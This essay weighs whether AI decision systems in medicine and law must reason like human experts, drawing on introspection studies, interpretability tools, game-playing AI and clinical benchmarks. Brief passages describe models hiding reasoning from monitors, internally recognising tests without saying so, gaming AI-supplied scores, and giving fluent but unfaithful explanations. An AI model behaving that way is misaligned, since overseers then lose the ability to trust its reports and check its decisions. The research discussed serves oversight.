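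The researchers invented 100 decision makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth might prefer low ceilings. The researchers then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples showed which option the character chose but never the weights.

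When the models made new choices for the characters, the weights that best fitted those choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had mostly worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't work out the weights from their earlier choices, which they couldn't see, and they couldn't guess them from common sense about condos, because the weights were random.

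Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report weights accurately, using the correct answers for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences the models had not been taught and had to assume. The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights that fitted their choices.

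| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Taught preferences, before training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Taught preferences, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

As a check, the researchers put the question to the original models, which had never learned the characters' preferences. Their answers correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the trained models were using. The trained models had evidently learned something about their own decisions that they could describe, although nobody had shown them a description.

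Plunkett and colleagues compare the improved results with the figure of about 0.80 for people. The comparison is loose because the human figure is an average over individuals, while this study pooled the attributes of all 100 characters.

The researchers don't claim that the models introspect. Learning to choose as Macbeth does may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes, without their examining how they chose. The results for new characters are harder to interpret because common sense could have helped the models. A model that assumes most people like quiet apartments may both choose quiet ones and report caring about quiet, and the training may have taught it to express such assumptions on the right scale. The experiments covered only choices between options with listed attributes, and both models date from 2024.

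These results are compatible with the hint tests, because Plunkett and colleagues asked about five named attributes, while the hint tests measure whether a model mentions an influence that nobody asked about. A physician who asks an AI how much waiting time counted might get a fairly accurate answer, but is unlikely to ask whether the order of patients in the file mattered.

Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train advanced models directly on their chains of thought, because the models could learn to hide their reasoning. Plunkett's team hopes that training models to describe their decisions will make chains of thought more faithful without that danger, but they haven't tested this.

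### Reading models in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that AI is getting harder to oversee because newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. A chain of thought can't fully record work the model does outside it, so researchers increasingly try to read the model's internal activity directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. It uses two copies of the model. The first receives the numbers that make up the model's internal state at one moment and describes them in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description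 has to carry information about the original state.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed such findings with other methods because the tool's training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. In principle, training could lead the first copy to use wording that lets the second rebuild the numbers but misleads a human reader.

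*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers have shifted from trying to understand models completely to applications that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. They find tools that translate a model's internal activity into text useful, but not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

A hospital that uses an AI to allocate kidneys would therefore have to test its explanations. If the AI's stated reason for choosing a patient is their long wait, engineers can shorten the wait in the file and see whether the choice changes. They can also reorder the patients, or change a detail that should be irrelevant, and check whether the choice changes while the AI still gives the same kind of reasons. These tests catch only the influences that someone thinks to test for, but engineers can run thousands of them on an AI and hardly any on a surgeon.

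## Whether an accurate decision also needs reasons

Testing an AI's explanations takes time and money, and a hospital may find that its most accurate system gives poor explanations. Some philosophers would say the hospital should use that system anyway. If an AI picks the right treatment more often than doctors do, patients are better off with it, even if nobody can say why it works. Premise 4 requires an AI to reason as the expert does and report that reasoning truthfully, but on this view patients don't need that.

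### Trusting the record

Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still don't know exactly how it relieves pain. People trust such drugs because of clinical trials, and because they believe the regulators who review the trials care about patients' safety.

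Doctors have been wrong even when they had a good explanation for what they did. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the plausible theory that taking more tissue would leave less cancer behind. Trials eventually showed that patients did as well with less drastic surgery.

This argument draws on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) describes a version that Durán and Jongsma developed for medical AI, in which a doctor can be justified in trusting an AI's recommended dose of chemotherapy simply because the AI is reliable. But a high test score isn't enough. Software that rates people's criminality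 from photographs of their faces might do well on a test and still fail Durán and Jongsma's standard, because experts have good grounds for thinking that faces don't reveal criminality. So even under this view, people need reasons when they approve a system, though not for each decision it makes.

Buijsman objects that an accurate AI doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the final decision about the patient. In one experiment he describes, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for people working alone, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the AI. In another experiment, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an AI that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they stopped making an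 effort.

These results show that a hospital has to test the doctor and the AI together, but not that explanations would have helped. Buijsman concedes that the explanations engineers can currently offer are usually inadequate.

### The chicken sexer

Philosophers often test reliabilism on the chicken sexer, who sorts day-old chicks by sex for a hatchery. Skilled sorters classify about a thousand chicks an hour with very few mistakes. In the philosophers' version, the sorters don't know how they do it. A reliabilist says that the sorter still knows which chicks are female, and that the hatchery would be foolish to demand reasons.

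Real chick sexing relies on a cue that can be taught. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar told novices where to look on the chick and what shape to look for, and the novices then judged photographs about as well as professionals did. Even if nobody had identified the cue, the hatchery wouldn't need reasons, because it could check the sorter's accuracy by waiting a few weeks to see which chicks became hens. The sorter also answers one simple question about thousands of similar chicks, no one has a right to appeal the decision, and a mistake costs little.

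Few high-stakes decisions are like the hatchery sorter's. The sorter's record would be a weaker guide if the hatchery switched to a new breed, and a hospital gets unfamiliar cases every week. A defendant can object to a bail decision, and the judge gets nothing like the feedback available at the hatchery.

### What reasons are for

Reasons help people contest a decision. Suppose a court's AI recommends detaining a defendant mainly because the file says they once missed a hearing. If the file is wrong, the defendant can correct it, but only if they know the missed hearing counted. The explanation also has to be faithful to how the AI reached its recommendation. If the AI cited the seriousness of the charge instead, the defendant would argue the appeal on the wrong issue.

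This is a difficulty for philosophers who think justification is enough. Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which make the act right. They think an AI needs only normative reasons behind it, and compare it to a trial judge whose ruling is under appeal. The appeals court considers whether the judge's stated reasons are sound, not what motivated the judge. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, likewise argue that people who want to contest a decision benefit more from seeing why it is correct than from seeing inside the algorithm.

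But an appeals court usually takes the facts as the trial court found them. The defendant with the false record is disputing a fact and needs to know which facts the system used.

As a compromise, some popular tools keep a complex model and explain its decisions with a simpler one. Babic and colleagues illustrate one such tool, LIME, with the example of Steve, whose loan application a complex model has refused. LIME fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the complex model for applicants similar to Steve. The weights might show, for example, that a higher income would have got him the loan. Another applicant would get different weights, because a weighted sum can imitate the complex model closely only across similar applicants. Babic and colleagues regard the result as a rationalization, but *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximations can help clinicians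 understand a system, work with it more accurately and justify their decisions. Steve can use the approximation too, provided someone has checked that raising the income on his application changes the complex model's decision.

Reasons also help people catch errors in unusual cases. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. Engineers generally discover such mistakes only through extensive testing, because they don't understand the system well enough to predict them.

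Testing can miss an error if the test data have the same flaw as the training data. Models trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die associated asthma with a lower risk of death. This was because hospitals were sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Using such a model to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

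Defenders of opaque AI reply that the prediction was correct for patients who got the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question. That is true, but the model would have done very well in tests on the hospital's records. To notice the danger, someone had to see that having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk.

Knowing the reasons for a decision also helps to establish who is responsible when it goes wrong. The physician may have entered the wrong data, the engineers may have trained the system to predict the wrong thing, or the hospital may have used it on patients it was never meant for. Grant, Behrends and Basl (*What we owe to decision-subjects*, 2023) argue that decision makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system can violate those duties. If so, a patient who doesn't get a kidney might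 have grounds for complaint even if the system's overall record is good.

The argument from reliability fails for choices that have no measurable right answer, so people can defend those choices only by giving reasons for them. No trial can show, for example, that the patient who waited longest should get the kidney. Engineers can measure how often an AI agrees with physicians, but the physicians may be wrong.

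Babic and colleagues accept this, and point out that being open about the rule isn't enough either. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs that lowers the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car. Nobody should accept that rule, even though everyone could understand it.

### A legal duty to explain

Since May 25, 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions that computers make without human involvement (Article 15(1)(h)). Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) note in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that the regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the particular decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding.

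The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted the binding article broadly. In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula doesn't satisfy this duty. Because the explanation must describe what was actually done, a merely plausible one isn't enough either. But the court didn't require the procedure to resemble human reasoning. These rules also may not apply when a physician makes the final choice after consulting an AI.

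The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk systems, but an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for such systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

### Are machines held to a higher standard?

Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people demand more of AI than of each other. The human brain is also largely a black box, and a loan officer may favor a well-dressed applicant without realizing it, then give a respectable reason for the decision. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but think it should be the kind people give each other, in terms of what the decision maker was trying to achieve and what they believed. For example, a judge's written reasons justify the ruling without describing what happened in the judge's brain.

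According to BPS Research Digest, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think the double standard arises partly because people who object to opaque algorithms wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. The research on stockings and switched photographs suggests that this belief is often wrong.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people, but argues that what stays hidden in people is less dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so we know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data, and might discriminate in ways that nobody has thought to look for. A hospital can guess from experience that a surgeon who slept badly will turn down too many organs, but it has no such experience with a new AI.

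Hill's reply is convincing for new systems, but less so for a system that stays the same for years and builds up a record. Hill also overstates how uniform people are, as the differences among radiologists and among transplant surgeons show.

Another reply is that giving a reason can shape later decisions. If a judge says that one missed hearing justifies detention, lawyers can hold the judge to that in the next case. People also tend to act in line with their own explanations. In follow-ups to the experiment with switched photographs, people who had explained choosing a face they had not chosen later did choose it. Their explanation was false, but it predicted their later choices fairly well. An AI's explanation has no such effect on its later decisions unless engineers make sure that it does.

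The form of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend has also become riskier since 2018, because language models now write fluent, human-sounding reasons for almost anything. These reasons can be false, as when a model claimed to have carried the 1. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence for an AI's reasons than for a person's, especially because engineers can test an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can test a judge. Where people's explanations are poor, hospitals and courts can address the double standard by asking people for better ones.

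### What people say they want

The case for an AI that reasons as its user does depends largely on what users want and can understand. The arguments above don't show that an AI should reason this way, because a defendant can contest a decision made by a simple formula, and an engineer can see that a formula treats asthma as a good sign, even if the formula is very unlike a doctor's thinking.

Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 Americans online, excluding eight who took unusually little or much time. They described three kinds of AI. Process-Hidden AI can't accurately explain how it reached a decision. Machine-Reasoning AI can, but its reasoning may feel "unfamiliar or foreign". Human-Reasoning AI can too, and its reasoning mirrors how "a thoughtful, informed person" would approach the problem.

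When told to assume that all three kinds of AI were equally accurate, 86.6% of participants said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI. This was easy to agree to, since one situation was enough. When asked about 16 particular uses, a statistically significant majority chose Human-Reasoning AI for five, including giving advice on moral dilemmas, allocating scarce medical resources, deciding bail and choosing military targets. People leaned toward Machine-Reasoning AI for troubleshooting software and flagging credit card fraud, and toward the AI that couldn't explain its decisions for predicting the weather.

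People therefore wanted humanlike reasoning mostly for decisions that involve values as well as facts, where the argument from reliability is also weakest.

Survey respondents also rated, from 0 to 5, how much various qualities would increase their trust in an AI when stakes were low and when they were high. The table shows how much each average rating rose from low to high stakes.

| Quality of the AI | Rise in rating |
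|---|---|
| Gives a clear explanation | 0.80 |
| Corrects errors and biases the user is prone to | 0.76 |
| Is accurate and reliable | 0.65 |
| Lets the user adjust how it decides | 0.55 |
| Decides as the user would, given enough time and information | 0.37 |

Higher stakes raised the importance of an AI making similar decisions less than they raised the importance of any other factor measured. People who want an AI to correct their biases also don't want an exact copy of themselves. Both results are more consistent with people wanting an AI to reason in ways they endorse than with wanting it to copy what they actually do.

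The survey has serious limits as evidence about experts, because the participants were members of the public imagining, for example, that they ran a hospital. Keswani and colleagues call for research on people with different kinds of expertise. The researchers stipulated equal accuracy, so the answers don't show how many extra deaths or wrongful detentions people would accept to get familiar reasoning. The wording may also have favored familiar reasoning by describing it as "thoughtful" and "informed" and the alternative as "foreign".

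A thoughtful, informed person sounds like someone who deliberates. Most importantly, the survey didn't include an AI that copies intuition and recognizes the answer as a veteran nurse does, so it can't show whether people would want one.

### Triage and shared priorities

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) explains why accuracy is hard to define in military triage, where medics decide whom to treat first. One medic may treat several moderately injured soldiers to save as many lives as possible, while another goes to the soldier closest to death. Both may be competent, and there may be no agreed answer to score them against.

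Keswani and colleagues report that in *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (Summerville and colleagues, 2025), both triage experts and people recruited online were more willing to trust an AI, and to hand decisions over to it, if they thought it made medical decisions the way they would.

"As they would" could mean with the same priorities or by the same steps. In the related project that Cohn and colleagues describe, the researchers gave people difficult scenarios, profiled each person's priorities from their choices, and measured how closely an AI's pattern of decisions matched that profile. An AI could score well while reasoning completely differently. So this kind of research supports giving an AI the medic's values more strongly than it supports copying the medic's thinking.

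The match may not have to be close, either. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who took more or less personal risk than they did, within professional limits. But medics who ignored group membership often refused to delegate to someone who favored their own group. The medics seem to have cared more about ruling out reasons they found unacceptable than about similarity.

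### Looking thoughtful

People also judge decision makers by how they appear to think. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 13 studies, 11 with people and two with older ChatGPT models. Participants read short descriptions of someone who solved complex problems either by quick intuition or by long reflection, then rated that person's reasoning. They preferred the deliberate thinker even when both had scored 95% on earlier problems. They still did so when they had only a few seconds to answer, so the preference itself seems to be intuitive.

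In one study, participants could win a pound by betting on which of four people would solve a problem. The accurate deliberator drew 76.8% of the bets and the accurate intuitive thinker 21.6%. This shows that the preference for the deliberator was not just politeness, but if the two were equally good, choosing the deliberator did not lower participants' chance of winning. The study also described accuracy only as "very high", so some participants may have assumed that the deliberator was a little better.

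Whether people prefer intuition or deliberation depends on the decision. In *Deciding to be Authentic*, Oktar and Lombrozo asked people to consider choices in which intuition favored one option and careful analysis the other. People gave intuition a larger role in romance than in investments, and further experiments linked this difference to authenticity, the sense that a choice should reflect who someone really is. When authenticity mattered more, people also viewed taking advice from an expert or an AI less favorably. People may therefore not want an AI to supply the intuition for decisions in which they most want to rely on it.

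Participants also said that they relied too much on intuition and too little on deliberation. If experts feel the same way, an AI built on the reasoning they endorse would deliberate more than they do. Whether it would make better decisions depends on the task, as the chess players and medical students showed.

All of this evidence is about whom people trust, not who deserves that trust. In *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, Dolan (2025) quotes De Neys as saying that the studies measured beliefs about good thinking, not how accurate intuition or deliberation is. De Neys and Raoelison warn that people and AI systems could win undeserved trust by presenting their advice as carefully considered. A language model that writes three paragraphs before its answer looks like a deliberate thinker even if the paragraphs had no effect on the answer.

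Similar reasoning could make trust more accurate if it helped users notice when an AI was wrong. A physician might spot a bad step more easily in a familiar kind of argument. Keswani and colleagues find this plausible but say that nobody has directly tested whether people understand familiar reasoning better. They cite a study in which dermatologists trusted an AI more when its explanations overlapped with their own. That could be dangerous if the AI and the dermatologist made the same mistake, because the overlap would reassure the dermatologist that it was correct. To test whether similar reasoning helps doctors catch errors, researchers would have to give them some cases in which the AI is wrong, vary how closely its reasoning resembles theirs, and count how many of its errors they catch.

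## AI that imitates neither, and AI that combines the two

An AI doesn't have to think like a dermatologist to recognize skin cancer. It could learn by trial and error, without copying anyone's intuition or deliberation. It could also combine a fast process with a slow one. Engineers have built systems that do both, and the clearest measurements come from board games.

### Learning Go without human games

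In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, defeated Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. Early versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between people (Google DeepMind, 2017). A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that immediately estimates from the board position how promising each move is and who is winning. A search then explores what might follow the most promising moves, using the network to assess the positions it reaches. During training, the program ran 1,600 of these explorations before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Training then adjusted the network to bring its initial move estimates closer to the search's results, and its estimates of who was winning closer to the game's actual outcome.

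Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that, after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. They also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but it played worse.

The researchers then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and rated it against earlier versions. They also rated its network alone, which played its top-ranked move without searching ahead.

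| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network and search | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | No | 3,055 |

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. The full program led its own network by 2,130 points. If the scale holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

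Recognition alone was still nearly as strong as the complete program that had beaten the European champion. But the network had learned its skill by imitating the search's conclusions, so the ratings measure how much search adds to a trained network during a game, not how good the network would have been without search during training.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered some standard human opening sequences and later tended to play variations that professionals didn't know. Although it didn't copy human players, it used recognition to suggest moves and search to test them, as the fire commander did with rescue equipment.

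### Reasoning that is hard to read

Developers often teach language models to reason by training them on worked examples written by people. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped this step for its R1-Zero model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company's researchers suspected human ways of reasoning might keep a model from finding better ones. They rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for separating its reasoning from its answer, but not for reasoning in any particular way.

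During this training, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, steps that the researchers say people often leave out of written solutions. But it relied on people more than AlphaGo Zero did, because it had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before this training began.

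R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, the researchers added thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. The table compares R1-Zero with the finished R1 and with an early version of R1 trained on the readable examples.

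| Test | R1-Zero | Early R1 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Programming contests (percentile) | 80.4 | 84.5 | 96.3 |

The researchers attribute the early version's low mathematics scores to the small number of examples, so the scores are not clear evidence that human reasoning holds a model back. After more training, the final model did better than R1-Zero on two of these tests and worse on the other two. DeepSeek's hypothesis is therefore plausible, but these results don't establish it. The results also show that a model rewarded only for its answers can develop reasoning that people struggle to follow, which matters wherever someone has a right to know the reasons for a decision.

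### A cheap and reliable score

AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero could both learn by trial and error because a computer could score their attempts automatically. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one. Scoring also took little enough computation to repeat on a huge scale. AlphaGo Zero could lose games without harming anyone, and it played 29 million of them during its 40 days of training.

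DeepSeek's researchers say that this approach depends on "a reliable verifier", and that one is hard to build for tasks such as writing. When another AI model supplies the score, the model in training may find ways to earn a high score without doing the task well.

Diagnosis meets this condition better than most high-stakes decisions. Biopsies and laboratory cultures often establish what was wrong, so an AI can practice on old cases without endangering anyone. But the records contain only the tests that doctors ordered. Unlike a Go program, which can try any legal move and get the result, an AI practicing on these records can't find out what a different scan would have shown.

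Kidney allocation is harder because it can take years to learn how long a kidney lasts, and nobody ever learns how long it would have lasted in another patient. Similarly, bail records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Engineers could simulate burning buildings, but the AI would also learn the simulator's mistakes.

Value questions, such as how much a long wait should count, have no outcome to score. A hospital could train the AI on physicians' ratings of its choices, but the AI would then learn to satisfy the physicians, which is another form of imitation.

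### An AI and two emergency physicians

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. o1 is a general-purpose model that reasons before it answers. The model and two experienced physicians listed possible diagnoses at three stages of each case, working from the text in the patients' records. Two other physicians rated the lists without knowing who had written them, and nearly always said they couldn't tell whether the writer was human.

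The table shows how often each list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model did best at every stage, though the differences were statistically significant only at the first two. This is strong evidence that an AI can be good at diagnosis without being designed to reason like an emergency physician. Newer models have since replaced the one tested.

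However, the study could not test the physicians' trained perception, because they never saw the patients. A physician in the emergency room can see that someone is gray and sweating, or hear how hard they are breathing. The neonatal nurses' skill depended on cues like these, and a comparison based on text leaves out any that nobody wrote down.

The study also didn't test whether patients would do better. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions are often about which patients to treat first and where to send them, not about naming the disease. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objects in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model gave second opinions and did not make decisions in real time or manage patients.

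Other studies have been less favorable to AI. In *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* (2026), which followed 120 patients, the physicians' first diagnosis matched the final reference diagnosis in 90.8% of cases, compared with 65.0% for ChatGPT-5.2. The models had structured clinical data and chest X-rays, while the physicians presumably also had the patient in front of them. o1's advantage was largest at triage, but Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models were weak at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing. A hospital's results may depend on the model, the patients and what their records contain.

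### Turning search into recognition

AlphaGo Zero's training method has a more general form called expert iteration, in which a slow process teaches a fast one. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe it using the board game Hex:

1. A fast network plays games to produce a variety of positions.
2. A slow search analyzes each position.
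3. The network learns to imitate the search's conclusions.
4. The improved network guides the next search, which makes the search stronger.
5. The cycle starts again.

One search program initially ran 10,000 simulated games before each move, without help from a neural network. A network trained to imitate it won 87 of 162 games against it while choosing moves without any search. For this task, the network had learned from slow analysis to make immediate judgments.

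The network's intuition also improved the search much more than doubling the amount of deliberation did. With the network suggesting moves, the search won 97% of its games against the original version. Doubling the number of simulations without a network raised the win rate only to 56%.

Anthony and colleagues trained one network on only the move that the search chose, and another on how much the search explored each move. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was a stronger player. It had learned which alternatives were nearly as good, so its mistakes tended to be less serious. Similarly, an engineer recording a physician's decisions to train an AI could ask the physician how close the second choice came.

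*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies this approach to language models. If it works for medical reasoning, a model could learn to immediately make a diagnosis that an earlier version reached only after pages of analysis. So whether a task is intuitive or deliberate depends on the current system and can change with more training.

If the newer model writes out the earlier model's analysis but no longer goes through those steps, the text is misleading because it describes how the earlier model reached the answer rather than how the newer one did.

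### When writing out the steps hurts

Having a model deliberate about everything can make it less accurate, although it would be simpler. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) took six kinds of task in which thinking in words makes people do worse and tested whether it does the same to AI models.

In one task, a model received 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then had to classify a new string as following or breaking them. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned step by step. Guessing would have scored 50%. On a subset of these problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning, while o1-preview, which always reasons first, scored 57.7%. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

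Another task shows how reasoning can mislead. Models had to learn which of two categories each of ten vehicles belonged to. One feature gave the right category for eight of them, and each vehicle had a unique license plate. Answering directly, GPT-4o learned the whole list in an average of 2.9 passes. With step-by-step reasoning, it took 12.5 and often failed to finish within the limit of 15. It got stuck at about eight correct answers, apparently because it kept looking for a general rule instead of remembering the two exceptions.

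Reasoning also reduced accuracy at matching faces in all six models tested, though one model's drop could be due to chance. Results on the other three kinds of task were mixed. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of problems, and it mostly helped models choose between apartments with 80 features each. People may struggle with such choices because they can't keep all the details in mind, whereas the models had access to every detail.

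These tasks aren't typical, because Liu and colleagues chose them to find failures. Results for newer models are mixed too. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that reasoning lowered one current model's accuracy on some tasks involving individual letters and made almost no difference to another's. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found little evidence that too much reasoning significantly harms accuracy in a family of models that can answer with or without reasoning.

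Fast association can introduce bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning reduced models' implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings. A hospital might therefore want a model to answer quickly when it matches patterns in a scan but to reason when a patient's race or sex might wrongly influence a recommendation, though the hospital would have to test both choices.

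### Changing a diagnosis

An AI that combines recognition with analysis must also revise its first answer when new information warrants it. Medical schools test this skill with script concordance questions. For example, students might read about a patient with a swollen leg and a possible blood clot, then learn that the patient had surgery last week. They say whether the surgery makes a clot more or less likely, and by how much.

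In 2025, McCoy and colleagues published an AI benchmark made up of 750 such questions. The questions come from ten sets covering several medical specialties, according to PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* The ten models tested did about as well as junior medical students but worse than senior residents and experienced physicians, ICT&health reports in *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*. The models had particular trouble with irrelevant facts. For example, a model told that the patient's sister has hay fever might explain how this affects the diagnosis, while an experienced physician would ignore it.

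These tests usually give credit for agreeing with a panel of experienced clinicians, so a model that disagreed for a good reason would lose points. Still, it is worrying when a system meant to check evidence treats an irrelevant fact as relevant.

One response is to have a separate part of the system look for contrary evidence. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which appeared in *Science* in October 2026, uses one language model to play five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch costs and review the work.

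*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a patient with weak legs, frequent falls, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve problems and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's earlier stomach surgery and lack of fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. On 304 difficult published cases, MAI-DxO was right about 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could look things up. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) notes that the physicians were generalists working on a controlled challenge, so the comparison doesn't show how specialists would do with real patients.

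### An alarm and a separate check

A hospital could use the same division of labor for infections in newborns. A fast model trained on past cases could continuously monitor each infant's heart rate, breathing and temperature for patterns that come before an infection. It could raise an alarm before anyone can say what is wrong.

A second system then analyzes the infant's record. It lists the evidence for and against an infection, considers other explanations, such as an incubator that is too warm, and suggests a test to distinguish between them. The hospital doesn't tell it about the alarm, and also sends it the records of some infants for whom there was no alarm, so that it can't treat the request as a sign of illness.

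Here is how this might work for 1,000 invented cases, 10 of them with an infection.

| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 1 | 891 |
| Alarm, and the analysis suspects infection | 8 | 20 |
| Alarm, but the analysis does not | 1 | 79 |

The alarm alone flags 108 infants, of whom 9, or 1 in 12, are infected. The analysis also flags 28 of them, of whom 8, or more than 1 in 4, are infected. A doctor could see those 28 infants immediately. But if the analysis could cancel an alarm, the hospital would miss one infected infant whom the fast model had caught.

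A nurse could instead examine the other 80 infants, and the system could check them again an hour later. The fast model may be responding to a real pattern that the analysis can't express, as radiologists do when they glimpse a mammogram. The hospital would have to decide whether 80 examinations are worth the chance of catching one more infection.

The record should list each contribution separately. It might show that the fast model raised an alarm at 2:14, mainly because of a change in heart rate, and that the separate analysis rated infection unlikely because the infant was feeding normally. It would also show that a nurse then found the infant unusually limp, and that the doctor ordered a blood test because of this finding. If someone later combined all this into one argument for the test, readers couldn't tell that the analysis had rated infection unlikely.

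When the blood test comes back, the hospital can use the record to see which part of the system was right. If the doctor acted on an alarm that nobody can justify in words, the hospital can say so honestly in the record and note how often such alarms have been correct.

### Testing whether the check is independent

The analysis might only produce reasons to believe the alarm. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models often worked backward from the answer options to justify one. It helped to make them reason first and then compare their conclusion with the options. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model's reasoning led it to search for confirmation of its assumptions, when a neutral search would have found the answer.

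Hiding the alarm from the analysis should reduce this danger, but information about it can still leak through, for instance if a nurse mentions it in the notes. To measure how much a leak would affect the analysis, the hospital can use old records of 200 infants who turned out to be healthy. The system analyzes each record twice, once with an added note saying that the alarm went off and once with an added note saying that it didn't.

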